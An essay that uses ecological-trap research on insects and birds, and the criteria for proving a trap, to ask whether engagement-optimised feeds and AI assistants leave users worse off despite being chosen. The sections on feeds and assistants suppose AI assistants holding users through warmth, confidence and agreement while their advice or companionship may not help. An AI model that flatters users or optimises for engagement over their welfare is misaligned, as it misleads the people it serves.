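# Ecological traps as a model for engagement-optimised AI: when users' choices diverge from their welfare

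## What is an ecological trap?

An ecological trap is a habitat that animals like as much as, or more than, other habitats within reach where they would survive or breed better. The idea comes from the study of wildlife in landscapes that people have changed. It might also explain why people keep returning to social media feeds and AI assistants that may leave them worse off.

Mayflies on asphalt are one of the best-understood cases. Young mayflies grow up in water, and the short-lived winged adults mate in swarms and normally lay their eggs on the surface of a stream or lake. *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six species that swarmed, mated and laid eggs on a dry asphalt road beside a mountain creek near Budapest. A single female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all the eggs laid on the road die.

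Asphalt attracts mayflies because it reflects horizontally polarised light, which they use to find water. Sunlight vibrates in all directions across its line of travel, but reflection from a smooth, dark surface leaves mostly the horizontal vibrations. This polarisation is often clearer from asphalt than from a creek. Some of the light that enters a stream comes back out vibrating vertically, which weakens the horizontal signal, and ripples disrupt it further. Asphalt absorbs the light that enters it, so only the surface reflection is left.

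To check that polarisation was the cue, Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted landings. At the busiest moment of one evening, 166 mayflies landed within half a minute on a ten-centimetre square of shiny black plastic. None landed on squares of white plastic and aluminium foil of the same size. The black plastic polarised 55 per cent of the light it reflected, the white plastic 8 per cent and the foil 3 per cent. Matt black cloth, which was just as dark but polarised little, drew hardly any insects, so darkness alone cannot explain the result. No trial offered mayflies a choice between road and creek, so the claim that they find the road more attractive is an inference from the light measurements and from how the swarms behaved.

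### Why animals choose by cues

Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, point out that animals often have to choose a habitat before they can observe what will decide their success there. A female mayfly has to choose where to lay her eggs without knowing whether they will hatch. A bird that settles in spring will need insects for its young weeks later, and it cannot count those insects yet, but it can see fresh green leaves. If places with green leaves in spring have had plenty of insects in summer for long enough, natural selection favours birds that settle where the leaves are green.

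The leaves are a cue, a perceptible feature that an animal relies on because it cannot observe at the time how its choice will affect its fitness. Fitness is an organism's survival and reproductive success. A cue is useful only while it is correlated with fitness, and people can break that link in a few years, far faster than a preference evolves. The mayfly's preference has not changed and would still lead her to water in a valley without roads.

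Robertson and Hutto model this with two quantities for each habitat, its attractiveness and its suitability for survival and breeding. If an animal can choose between habitats X and Y, X is a trap when it is at least as attractive as Y but less suitable. A change in the environment can create a trap by making X more attractive, less suitable, or both.

### The cue strengthens

Suppose a bird judges habitat by shrub density, and land managers plant shrubs on poor ground, which makes it look better to the bird without improving it. If the planting raises shrub density to the level of good habitat, the bird will be as likely to settle on the poor ground as on the good. If the planting raises it above that level, the bird will choose the poor ground.

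Asphalt belongs here, although road builders added a new object that happens to carry the old cue rather than altering an existing habitat. Crude oil is a similar case. In *Dragonflies Find Crude Oil Visually More Attractive than Water*, Horváth, Bernáth and Molnár (1998) compared the two directly by leaving two trays half a metre apart on the Hungarian plain for two weeks. One held crude oil and the other held water with detergent, so that an insect touching either surface would stick. The oil caught 50 dragonflies and the water caught 2.

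The water was a weak attractant compared with the oil because it lay over pale soil and polarised only 4 per cent of its reflected light, and did so vertically. This arrangement imitated the Kuwaiti desert, where dark oil lakes lie among pale, sandy pools. Oil and water also smell different, so Horváth and colleagues ran a second trial with five trays of the same salad oil over differently shaded bottoms. The black and dark grey trays caught 70 and 75 dragonflies, the light grey 43, the white 28 and the aluminium 15. With smell held constant, the catch still broadly followed the polarisation.

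Biologists call an artificial cue of this sort a supernormal stimulus when it triggers a stronger response than the natural cue it resembles. Such stimuli exist because an animal's rule for choosing may have no upper limit. "The more polarised, the better" was a safe rule for aquatic insects when nothing on land polarised light more strongly than water. Natural water bodies polarise roughly 30 to 80 per cent of the light they reflect, while glass buildings, cars and solar panels commonly reach 95 to 100 per cent, according to Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*. The team placed oil trays in five shades beside tributaries of the Hudson River and caught 6,720 aquatic flies. In all seven families common enough to analyse, catches rose with polarisation and were especially high in the two darkest trays, which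 polarised more light than any natural water does.

In some species, the response to polarised light levels off. In the Hungarian salad-oil trial, the black tray polarised twice as much light as the dark grey one but caught no more dragonflies. Oil may attract these insects more than water does mainly because the nearby water is pale, so "supernormal" may overstate the effect.

### The habitat worsens and the cue stays

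If foresters spray a wood to kill insects, an insect-eating bird will still settle there as readily as in an unsprayed wood, because the leaves are as green as before even though the food is gone.

Robertson and Hutto cite the chestnut-collared longspur, a small songbird of the North American prairie, as an example of this pattern. In eastern Montana, crested wheatgrass, which farmers and land managers introduced from Asia, now grows in pure stands beside native prairie. In *Reproductive Success of Chestnut-collared Longspurs in Native and Exotic Grassland*, Lloyd and Martin (2005) followed 301 nests over two summers. Males settled in both grasses at the same pace in spring, with no sign that they preferred the prairie. Yet nests in native grass produced an average of 1.6 young, compared with 1.0 in wheatgrass, mainly because predators took more of the wheatgrass nests. Nestlings in wheatgrass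 also grew more slowly and weighed less when they left the nest, at 12.9 grams compared with 14.2 in native grass.

This case only loosely matches the sprayed wood. A foreign grass, wheatgrass, replaced the native ones, so the habitat's appearance may have changed along with its quality. Lloyd and Martin suggest that wheatgrass's early green growth may itself attract birds looking for a nest site. Robertson and Hutto acknowledge this but put the case in this category because the wheatgrass was ultimately as attractive as the native grass, while breeding success was lower there.

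### Both change at once

If the foresters' spray also made the leaves glisten and look fresher than any natural leaf, it would make the wood more attractive and less suitable at the same time.

Something close to this happens to indigo buntings, migratory songbirds that like to nest where forest meets open ground. In *The effects of patch shape on indigo buntings*, Weldon and Haddad (2005) tested the effect of edges using clearings of equal area cut into pine forest in South Carolina. Some were compact rectangles, and others had projecting wings that gave them 50 per cent more edge. In *The effects of patch shape and connectivity on nest site selection*, the 2004 thesis behind the paper, Weldon reports that the two shapes held similar numbers of buntings, but older males, which can displace younger ones, made up a larger share of the territory holders in the winged clearings. Of the males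 Weldon had ringed in winged clearings, 53 per cent returned to them the next year, compared with 28 per cent for rectangles, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

But females in the rectangles raised over 52 per cent more fledglings each than females in the winged clearings. Predators caused most of the nest failures, and Weldon suspects mainly snakes, because they hunt along edges. The vegetation was much the same in both shapes of clearing. Weldon guesses that the birds were responding to the edge itself and to the corners where the wings begin, which give singing males prominent perches.

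Buntings used to nest in short-lived natural openings that probably held few predators, so preferring edges did them little harm. Cutting a convoluted edge strengthens the cue and also brings in predators, so Robertson and Hutto assign the case to the third route.

### Severe traps, sinks and the opposite mistake

The longspurs did not distinguish the wheatgrass from prairie, so it was an equal-preference trap, in which the better and worse habitats are equally attractive and animals spread over both. In a severe trap, animals prefer the worse habitat, as appears to be the case with asphalt, oil and winged clearings. A severe trap does more damage for the same difference in quality, because it draws animals away from good habitat that still has room for them.

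A trap is also different from a sink, a habitat in which deaths exceed births. Animals may use a sink sensibly. When the best territories are full, a poor one is better than none, and the birds that take it would move if they could. A trap is defined by the animals' mistaken ranking of habitats, which researchers can establish without knowing whether the local population replaces itself. Using a published estimate that 56 per cent of adult buntings survive each year, Weldon calculated that both shapes of clearing were sinks. At 66 per cent survival, the rectangular clearings were net producers of birds. The winged clearings were traps at both survival rates, because the birds still favoured them and still bred worse there.

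Some ecologists call a preferred habitat a trap only if it is bad enough to shrink the population. Robertson and Hutto insist that a trap is a matter of individual behaviour. *Ecological traps* (2016), a review of the research, records both definitions. Robertson and Hutto's is the one that applies to people, because we can ask whether a person chose badly without first asking what happens to the population.

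Animals can also make the opposite mistake and avoid a habitat where they would do well. For example, a bird that recognises nesting places by their tall grass may ignore a restored meadow that has ample food and few predators but no tall grass. When there are only two habitats to choose from, this mistake and a severe trap both lead the animal to prefer the worse one. They differ in which habitat the animal misjudges, and therefore in which cue a manager would need to change. The harm can also differ. A bird that overlooks the meadow may do tolerably well in ordinary grassland, whereas a mayfly that overrates the road loses all the eggs she lays there.

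### From nesting ducks to evolutionary traps

Robertson and Hutto trace the idea to a 1972 paper by Dwernychuk and Boag about ducks nesting among gulls on islands. The eggs hatched well there, but many of the young then died. In 1978 Gates and Gysel reported that birds nested most densely near human-made forest edges, where predators robbed the most nests. Weldon credits Gates and Gysel with the term "ecological trap". Neither study measured preference in a way that would satisfy the criteria Robertson and Hutto later proposed, but both papers contained the central idea that animals might gather in the places that were worst for them.

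Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, pointed out that this reasoning applies beyond habitat. Animals also use cues to decide what to eat, when to breed and which mate to choose, and any of these decisions can go wrong when a once reliable cue misleads. Schlaepfer and colleagues called the wider class evolutionary traps, with ecological traps as the type that concerns where to live. For instance, sea turtle hatchlings find the sea at night by the light of the open horizon, so the lights of beachfront buildings can lead them inland. In laboratory tests, butterfly caterpillars readily ate non-native plants that were poisonous to them. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) also list mates, food and habitats among the things that animals misjudge after rapid change.

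Most definitions mention sudden change caused by humans. In *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, for example, Robertson and Chalfoun (2016) describe traps as the result of human activity that uncouples cues from their consequences. The change is typically sudden, but Robertson and Hutto do not think it has to be. A trap that covers only a small part of a species' range puts little selection pressure on the species as a whole, so it could persist for a long time.

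### Feeds, assistants and the people who choose them

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video on a video site. The user first encounters each item through cues such as a thumbnail, a headline, a familiar face or a count of other people's approval. The user learns only later, if at all, whether the time was well spent. "Evolutionary trap" would be the more exact term, since a feed is not a habitat, but a feed resembles one in that people spend hours there that they could have spent elsewhere.

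AI assistants are conversational systems built on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. People use them for work, advice or companionship. The cues users respond to are fluency, warmth, confidence and agreement, which may be fair signs of knowledge or care in a human adviser or friend. A user can notice these cues within a minute but may need months to find out whether the advice was sound or the companionship helped.

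Companies that run such systems can easily measure engagement, meaning clicks, watch time, session length, messages and return visits. These measures record what users do, much as a count of mayflies arriving at the road records where the insects go but not whether their eggs survive. For people, the counterpart of the eggs' survival is welfare, or how well a person's life goes for that person. Welfare is harder to measure than the number of fledglings in a nest, and accounts differ on what it consists of.

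One way round that difficulty is to assume that people's choices show what is best for them, or at least what they want. Economists call this revealed preference. It appeals because it respects people's own judgement and outsiders don't have to decide what is good for them. On this assumption, heavy use of a feed is evidence that the feed serves its users. The assumption fails in a trap. Applied to mayflies, it would rank the asphalt above the creek. We therefore need evidence about users' welfare that does not come from their choices to tell whether a feed or an assistant resembles the asphalt.

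## What must be shown before a feed or chatbot counts as a trap?

Ecologists called many habitats traps before they had agreed on what evidence the claim needed. Robertson and Hutto proposed three criteria. First, the animals must prefer one habitat to another, or like the two equally. Second, some reasonable measure of fitness must differ between the habitats. Third, fitness must be lower in the preferred or equally liked habitat than in another available one.

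The second and third criteria overlap, but a study can fail either. Researchers found that goldeneye ducks prefer nest sites near the shore and the forest edge but detected no cost to the ducks, so their study fails the second criterion. If the ducks had done better at the sites they preferred, the study would have passed the second criterion but failed the third, because the ducks would have been choosing well.

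Robertson and Hutto applied the criteria to 45 papers that claimed to have found a trap, or that other authors cited as having found one. Eight measured preference adequately, and five met all three criteria. Three of those five gave strong evidence because they replicated their comparisons: the studies of mayflies on asphalt, dragonflies on crude oil and buntings in winged clearings. The two that did not replicate theirs were the longspur study in Montana and a study of blackcaps. Blackcaps arriving in spring settled first in a plantation of black locust, a non-native tree, although predators destroyed more of their nests there than in the natural floodplain forest.

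The 40 papers that fell short are not necessarily poor studies, since many never set out to test for a trap. The test is more lenient than it looks. Robertson and Hutto accepted either adult survival or breeding success as a stand-in for fitness, and only one of the 45 papers estimated both. They also rated the mayfly study as strong, although it did not give the insects a choice between the road and the creek.

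### Why a crowd does not show a preference

Eighteen of the papers relied on the density of animals or nests as a sign of preference. Density is a poor sign because animals also crowd into places they did not prefer, as can happen when dominant birds hold the best territories and the others are left with worse habitat. Robertson and Hutto define preference as how likely an animal is to choose an option when others are available and it can detect them. Density doesn't show what other options were available.

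Animals can also gather in a place because others are already there. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* describes young reef fish that settle on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species live there. Someone who only counted the fish might wrongly conclude that they prefer dead coral.

Heavy use of a feed or an assistant does not by itself show that people prefer it to the alternatives. One person may scroll through the ranked feed because the app opens on it and they have never found the menu with the chronological version. Another may start scrolling out of habit. UDLAP's *Social Media, Wasting Time, and Product Traps*, a Mexican university's summary of a chapter by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports that people often spend more time on social media than they intend. A third person may talk to an AI companion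 every night because nobody else is awake. All three could log the same hours as someone who had compared the alternatives and chosen the one they liked best.

Robertson and Hutto list five better measures of preference:

- which habitat newly arrived animals fill first
- where the dominant animals live
- whether individuals stay or come back
- whether numbers hold steady from year to year
- which option animals pick in a choice experiment

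Some of these tests of preference also work for people. The closest equivalent to a dominant bird is a person with plenty of alternatives. If people with close friends, money and free evenings still choose an AI companion, that is better evidence of preference than its popularity among people who have nobody to talk to. Return visits are much weaker evidence in people than in birds. A bunting has to fly back from its winter quarters and could settle in a different clearing, but opening an app takes one tap and may be pure habit. Choice experiments transfer best, provided that neither option is the default and everyone knows about both.

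Five of the 45 papers used artificial nests, which researchers placed in different habitats to see how many of the nests predators would rob. Even if the data on predators are good, Robertson and Hutto reject this method as a test for traps because no bird chose the sites. Researchers who study recommender systems similarly run automated accounts and record what the software shows each one. Such an audit can establish that a feed serves harmful material, but not that anyone prefers the feed, because automated accounts have no preferences.

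### How the test has fared since

Hale and Swearer's review, *Ecological traps*, re-examined the methods a decade later and found that research still focused on a few habitat patches close together. Swearer, Morris and colleagues say that marine scientists have hardly looked for traps.

Courtois, Garant and colleagues (2021), in *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands*, followed 400 identical nest boxes on 40 farms in southern Québec for ten years. A choice experiment was impractical over such a large area, so they ranked each box by whether swallows laid eggs in it and how early in the spring they settled. They then checked whether each feature that made a box popular also made its occupants more successful.

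The swallows' preferences sometimes matched their breeding success. They avoided boxes close to forest, and late settlers who nested near forest fledged a smaller share of their young. But swallows also favoured farms with many insects in early May, which poorly predicted the food available when the chicks hatched and was unrelated to breeding success. They also favoured farms with many house sparrows, which compete for the boxes and destroy swallows' eggs, and clutches on those farms were more likely to fail completely. House sparrows arrived from Europe only in the 1850s, and Courtois and colleagues suggest that the swallows' preferences evolved among less aggressive neighbours.

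This approach suits feeds well because a feed has hundreds of features. Asking which features draw people in, and which of those also leave them better off, may be more useful than asking whether "the feed" is a trap. The swallow study is observational, though, so some unmeasured quality of the farms may explain its results. It also did not track the adults' survival or follow the young after they left the nest.

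Evidence of preference is still weak in some newer work. Ronalds Krams and colleagues, in a 2021 paper also titled *Ecological traps*, claimed to meet all three criteria with great tits in Latvian pine forest, where sawflies had stripped many of the trees. The evidence of harm is good. Fledglings were fewer and lighter in badly damaged forest, and no pair there laid a second clutch, while 17 pairs in healthy forest did. As evidence of preference, the paper reports that tits occupied 34 of 72 nest boxes in damaged forest and 31 of 60 in healthy forest. Natural holes were scarce in both, so a tit may have taken whatever box it found. But 29 boxes in healthy forest stayed empty, which suggests that birds in damaged forest could have nested there instead, unless territorial neighbours kept them out.

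A plausible trap can also turn out not to exist. *Detecting ecological traps in human-altered landscapes* (Swicegood, Ellison and colleagues, 2023) tested a suspicion that crop fields in Montana trap the thick-billed longspur, a songbird that likes bare, recently disturbed ground. Stubble fields look suitable when the birds arrive in April, but the fields are then tilled, seeded and sprayed, and the crop grows into the tall, dense cover that longspurs avoid. The team used sound recorders to compare how quickly birds filled the fields and native prairie, and monitored 222 nests over two summers. Both habitats filled at a similar pace, about a quarter of nests survived in each, and successful nests produced 2.9 young on average. Equal liking would have been enough for an equal-preference trap if the birds had bred less successfully in the fields, but the team found no significant loss of young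 there. The fields had obvious hazards, so obvious hazards in engagement-driven feeds are not enough to show that the feeds are traps.

*What do we know (and need to know)* (2021) combined 646 measurements from 38 papers on urban animals and found that cities, which are also often suspected of being traps, were more often safe habitats. The results varied widely, and part of the variation may come from how researchers measured preference and fitness.

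### The criteria for users

Biological fitness is the wrong measure for people. By that measure, an app that made its users miserable but led them to have more children would not count as a trap. When welfare replaces fitness, the three criteria translate as follows.

| Criterion | Evidence in animals | Evidence in users | What falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, or equal preference | The habitat that arriving animals fill first; choice experiments | The option people pick when they know about both, neither is the default and both are easy to reach | Hours of use, return visits, market share |
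| A difference in fitness or welfare | Survival or young raised in each habitat | Welfare under each option, measured separately from use | Harm under one option, with no measurement of the other |
| A worse result from the option chosen | Fewer young in the preferred habitat than in another within reach | Lower welfare than the same people would have had from another available option | A correlation between heavy use and low mood |

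Calling a feed or chatbot a trap requires a specific alternative to compare it with. Researchers can compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, with the same feed limited to half an hour a day, or with no feed at all. They can compare an assistant with a franker version of itself or with a human adviser. The same product could be a trap compared with one alternative and a good choice compared with another. For example, if an AI companion does a lonely person less good than a friend would, but no friend is available, choosing the companion is like a bird sensibly taking a poor territory when the good ones are full.

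The third criterion also concerns the people who choose the product, so an average over everyone can mislead. Suppose that 60 people in 100 would choose an assistant and gain one point of welfare each, while the other 40 would decline it and would lose three points each if they had to use it. A trial that assigned the assistant at random would find an average loss of 0.6 points, even though all 100 people would have chosen correctly for themselves. A product can also help people on average while trapping a minority. A trial therefore needs to record what people would have chosen as well as what happened to them.

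### Could choice itself measure welfare?

All this treats welfare as something to measure apart from choice. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), the economist Paul Samuelson wanted to explain what people buy without referring to the satisfaction it gives them. He required only that choices be consistent. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another is affordable should not buy the second basket on a day when the first is affordable too. The economist Nuno Martins, following Amartya Sen, calls this the "internal consistency" approach because it assesses behaviour without reference to anything outside it.

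Consistent choices can still be bad for the chooser, as the mayflies' are. Samuelson's theory was about demand, and to draw conclusions about welfare from it, an economist must also assume that people choose what is best for them.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, attacked that addition. Economists give a person a single ranking of options and expect it to describe the person's interests, welfare, moral judgements and actual choices all at once. Sen wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool." Sen was especially interested in commitment, where people knowingly choose something worse for themselves because they think it is right. For example, someone might watch distressing footage of a war every evening out of a sense of duty to the victims. A fall in mood would not show that this person had chosen badly, because they were not watching to feel better.

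*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* sets out another of Sen's objections. Saying that a choice reveals a preference assumes that the person has a preference in mind to reveal, and people sometimes act to hide what they prefer. A user who knows that a feed learns from clicks may avoid clicking on a story that looks interesting so that the feed doesn't show more like it.

False beliefs can also make choices a poor guide to preferences, as the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). Romeo takes poison because he believes that Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her. Hausman still treats people's preferences as decent evidence of what is good for them when they are pursuing their own benefit, know the relevant facts and judge well. By this standard, replaying a song is good evidence that a person enjoys it, because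 they have just heard it. Taking an assistant's advice about a marriage is much weaker evidence that the advice is good for them, since they don't yet know whether it is sound.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to rescue as much of revealed preference as they could. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they allow that choices can vary with circumstances that should not matter, such as the time of day or which option is the default. Write $X$ for the set of options, $d$ for the circumstances and $C(X,d)$ for what the person chooses. Then $x$ is better than $y$ for that person if

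$$y \notin C(X,d) \text{ whenever } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both in } X.$$

In words, the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. If someone picks the feed over a book at midnight and the book over the feed at breakfast, neither ranks above the other under this rule. An analyst may discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options, but needs evidence from outside the choices, such as from psychology, to justify doing so.

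In a severe trap that catches everyone every time, the choices never conflict. If no mayfly ever chose water when asphalt was near, the rule would rank asphalt above water. An analyst would have to discard those choices, based on the experiments with polarised light, to reach the right answer. The most careful theory of revealed preference therefore still requires other evidence to detect a trap, especially when the trap is most effective.

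### What welfare might consist of

Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into three kinds, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

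The three theories disagree about an AI companion that keeps someone cheerful for years while their friendships lapse. A hedonist will approve unless the friendships would have brought more pleasure. An objective-list theorist will count the lost friendships as a harm even if the person never misses them. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) makes the classic argument against hedonism by imagining a machine that could give us any experience we liked while we floated in a tank. Most people say they would not plug in, so they seem to care about more than how life feels. But their reluctance may partly reflect attachment to the life they have, since many would rather stay in the machine when asked to imagine that they have been in it all along.

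Desire theories of welfare look closest to revealed preference, but a case from Parfit shows how the two can differ. Suppose someone injects you with a drag that makes you wake every morning with a powerful desire for another dose. The doses are free and bring no pleasure, and you feel no pain as long as you take them promptly. If welfare were the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction would improve your life, because you would satisfy a strong new desire every day. Almost nobody would want that life. Parfit suggests counting only desires about one's life as a whole, or about a substantial part of it. A feed that creates an urge to check it and then relieves the urge is a milder version of the drug. On Parfit's revised theory, that relief doesn't add to the user's welfare unless the user wants a life that includes the habit.

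The objective list is easiest to compare with fitness, because an outsider can check whether someone has friends or has learned something. But somebody has to write the list, and people who reject an item may reasonably ask why it applies to them.

Researchers can sometimes judge a feed without first settling which theory of welfare is right. If a ranked feed left the people who chose it sadder, more isolated and more regretful about using it than a chronological feed would have, it would be worse for them on nearly any theory. Products that do well by one standard and badly by another are harder to judge.

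### Four measures that can disagree

Each way of measuring welfare has a weakness. Researchers can message people at random moments and ask how they feel. This fits a hedonist view of welfare and avoids relying on memory, but it misses benefits and losses that people do not feel at the time. Researchers can also ask people the next day whether they endorse or regret the time they spent. The answers reflect people's own values, but also their guilt about habits that others disapprove of.

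Objective outcomes such as sleep, exam results and time with friends do not depend on self-report, but they change slowly and have many causes. Researchers can compare very different products by willingness to pay, or by the payment a person would demand to give each one up. However, these amounts vary with income. They are also choices themselves, so a cue that misleads people about what a product does for them will also inflate the price they put on it.

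*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, reports an experiment in which two measures of welfare ranked the same experiences differently. In one trial, 32 students each held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14 degrees, for a minute. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by a degree, which made it less painful but still unpleasant. Asked which trial they would repeat, 22 students chose the longer one. This was the worse choice by total discomfort, since the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, but the better choice by their own later judgement, since they remembered the trial with the milder ending as less unpleasant.

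If welfare is how people feel from moment to moment, most of these students fell into something very like a trap, with the ending as the misleading cue, but not if welfare is what people endorse afterwards. Experiments with Facebook found a similar split: people who were paid to leave felt slightly better without it but still wanted substantial sums to stay away.

Ecologists also face conflicts like this, but they can combine the conflicting measures. In one of the swallow models, late settlers hatched more young on farms where many swallows had bred the year before, but in a separate analysis, a smaller share of such birds' hatchlings survived to leave the nest. Multiplying the number of hatchlings by the share that fledge gives the number of fledglings. Nobody has a formula that combines an evening's pleasure with the next morning's regret. People who study welfare rely on imperfect measures,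 as ecologists do, but they also disagree about what they are trying to measure.

Researchers who call a product a trap should name the measure they used, and they should choose it before seeing the results. With four measures available and no rule about which to use, a determined researcher could conclude that almost any feed is a trap, or that it isn't.

### The charge of paternalism

It may seem arrogant for a researcher to call users trapped if they say they like a feed and keep returning to it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden objects that economists who correct for people's mistakes tend to imagine a rational person inside the real one, whose true preferences are hidden by error. Sugden sees no psychological evidence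 that such a person exists. If I want the feed at midnight and the book at breakfast, it is unclear why my preference at breakfast should override the other.

Sugden's point concerns the diagnosis itself, not any policy that might follow from it. Doctors can establish that smoking shortens lives without supporting a ban on cigarettes, and ecologists could establish that a feed is a trap while leaving everyone free to use it, but pointing this out does not answer Sugden.

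A better reply is to let users set the standard. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in *Nudge* (2008), aim to make people better off by their own judgement. Sugden can ask which of their judgements counts, and sometimes there will be no answer, but people's judgements do not always conflict. Suppose people have tried both versions of a feed for several weeks and say, both at night and in the morning, that the chronological one suits them better, yet they drift back to the ranked one whenever it is easy to reach. An outsider who calls that a trap is applying the users' own judgement.

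Defenders of intervention also point out that companies already steer users by choosing the defaults. This weakens the argument that leaving a feed alone respects users' uninfluenced choices, but it does not show that anyone else would steer them better. The charge of paternalism is weak when users themselves complain, and strongest against a verdict they would reject even with full information and long experience, such as the claim that happy users of AI companions are missing out on real friendship.

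### Traps on the scale of humanity

The most ambitious attempt to extend traps to people is by Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*. For individuals, they consider well-being as well as biological fitness, using both objective measures, such as access to healthcare, and people's own reports of how content they are. They focus mainly on what they call Anthropocene traps, which arise at the scale of global society. Through seminars, questionnaires and workshops at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, they identified 14, including climate change, misinformation, increasingly autonomous AI and the loss of local social ties to digital life.

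They use well-being instead of fitness because scholars still argue about what fitness means for a species that deliberately changes its own culture, and because well-being lets them include the human abilities to anticipate trouble and set goals. But their criteria are much looser than Robertson and Hutto's. A phenomenon qualifies if it grew out of something initially beneficial, if it harms well-being globally or researchers have hypothesised that it will in the future, and if some mechanism makes it hard to escape. Nobody has to show that people prefer it to an available alternative, or that they would do better with the alternative.

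The word "severe" also changes meaning, from referring to the animals' preference to referring to the size of the harm. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe a severe trap as one with absolute negative effects on a population, and for people they grade severity by which areas of well-being suffer. For social media, they cite studies finding that its use correlates with mental health problems. This correlation could arise because social media harms people or because unhappy people use it more, and in either case it does not measure people's preferences.

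This looseness may be tolerable for a first map of global dangers, which is how the team presents its work. Arms races and fossil-fuel infrastructure do lock societies in, and nobody can run a choice experiment on a civilisation. But the criteria are too loose for feeds and assistants. Nearly any popular technology with suspected side effects could meet them, and it would be almost impossible for a study to test for a trap and find none, as the one on thick-billed longspurs did.

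### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested a feed or an AI assistant against all three criteria. Biologists have noticed that feeds resemble other things that exploit evolved tastes. Scientific American's *Social Media Is Junk Food for Information Foragers* explains the pull of social media by desires that humans evolved long before it existed. This explains the cue, but a cue can be strong without the product being worse than the alternatives. Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, takes an ecological approach to a different question, why some content succeeds online. Success depends partly on how well content serves the aims of the people who post it, such as managing their reputations, so popularity need not reflect the audience's tastes alone.

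Researchers could run such a test on a feed. Each participant would use the ranked and chronological versions for a month each, in random order, and record mood, sleep and next-day regret under both. Participants would then choose one version to keep, with neither as the default and switching equally easy in both directions. The feed would be a severe trap for those who knowingly chose the version that had left them worse off on a measure fixed in advance. If people chose the two versions equally often, researchers would need to find out whether they were indifferent or had strong but opposite preferences, since only indifference would suggest an equal-preference trap.

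An assistant would be harder to test, because some of its effects on users' judgement or friendships could take years to appear. A month-long trial might show which version people prefer but end before those effects appeared.

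## How does optimising for engagement separate choice from welfare?

A company can make its feed worse for users while trying to please them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host has to decide whether to refill it, but can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or would rather have them put out of reach, and would still finish a second bowl.

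Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model of someone scrolling through a feed. They split the user into two decision-makers, system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a visit:

- $v$, the average value of an item, for as long as the user still wants to be there
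- $W$, the outside option, or what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else
- $q$, the span, or the probability after each item that the user still wants more
- $p$, the moreishness, or the probability that an item triggers automatic consumption of the next one

At the start of a visit the user wants to be there, and each item is worth $v$ but costs $W$ in time. If the span is 0.9, the user has a one-in-ten chance of having had enough after each item, so this phase lasts ten items on average, or $1/(1-q)$ in general. After that the user would like to leave, but can do so only after an item that fails to trigger the next one. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which bring the user nothing and still cost $W$ each. Write $S$ for the user's expected utility over the whole visit and $T$ for its expected length in items:

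$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and the model assumes it correctly judges how visits tend to turn out. If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and $T$ is zero.

### Two feeds with the same session length

Suppose $v$ is 1.5, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.9, and nothing in the feed is moreish. The user looks at ten items, gains 0.5 from each and leaves with a utility of 5. The company then tries changes that make the feed more moreish and alter nothing else. At a moreishness of 0.8, each visit continues for four unwanted items, which lower the user's utility from 5 to 1. At 5/6, it continues for five, and the user gains nothing from the visit. Beyond that point, the user quits, and the session length drops from 15 items to zero.

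The company could instead have made the feed interesting for longer, by raising the span to 13/14 and leaving moreishness at zero.

| Version of the feed | $q$ | $p$ | Session length $T$ | Utility $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.9 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

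Two of these versions hold the user for 14 items, but one is worth 7 to the user and the other is worth 1. The company can measure $T$ but not $S$, so it cannot tell from average session length which of the two it has built.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. As long as the user still gains something from a visit, the company can make the feed slightly more moreish, which lengthens the visit without driving the user away. Once the gain has shrunk to zero, any further increase in moreishness makes the user leave.

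The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, but it mistakenly assumes that longer visits mean happier users, which would be reasonable if moreishness were zero. A charity that re-ranked the feed through a browser plug-in would make the same mistake if it could see only what people clicked and watched. Advertising revenue gives real companies another reason to lengthen visits, but choice and welfare separate in the model even without it.

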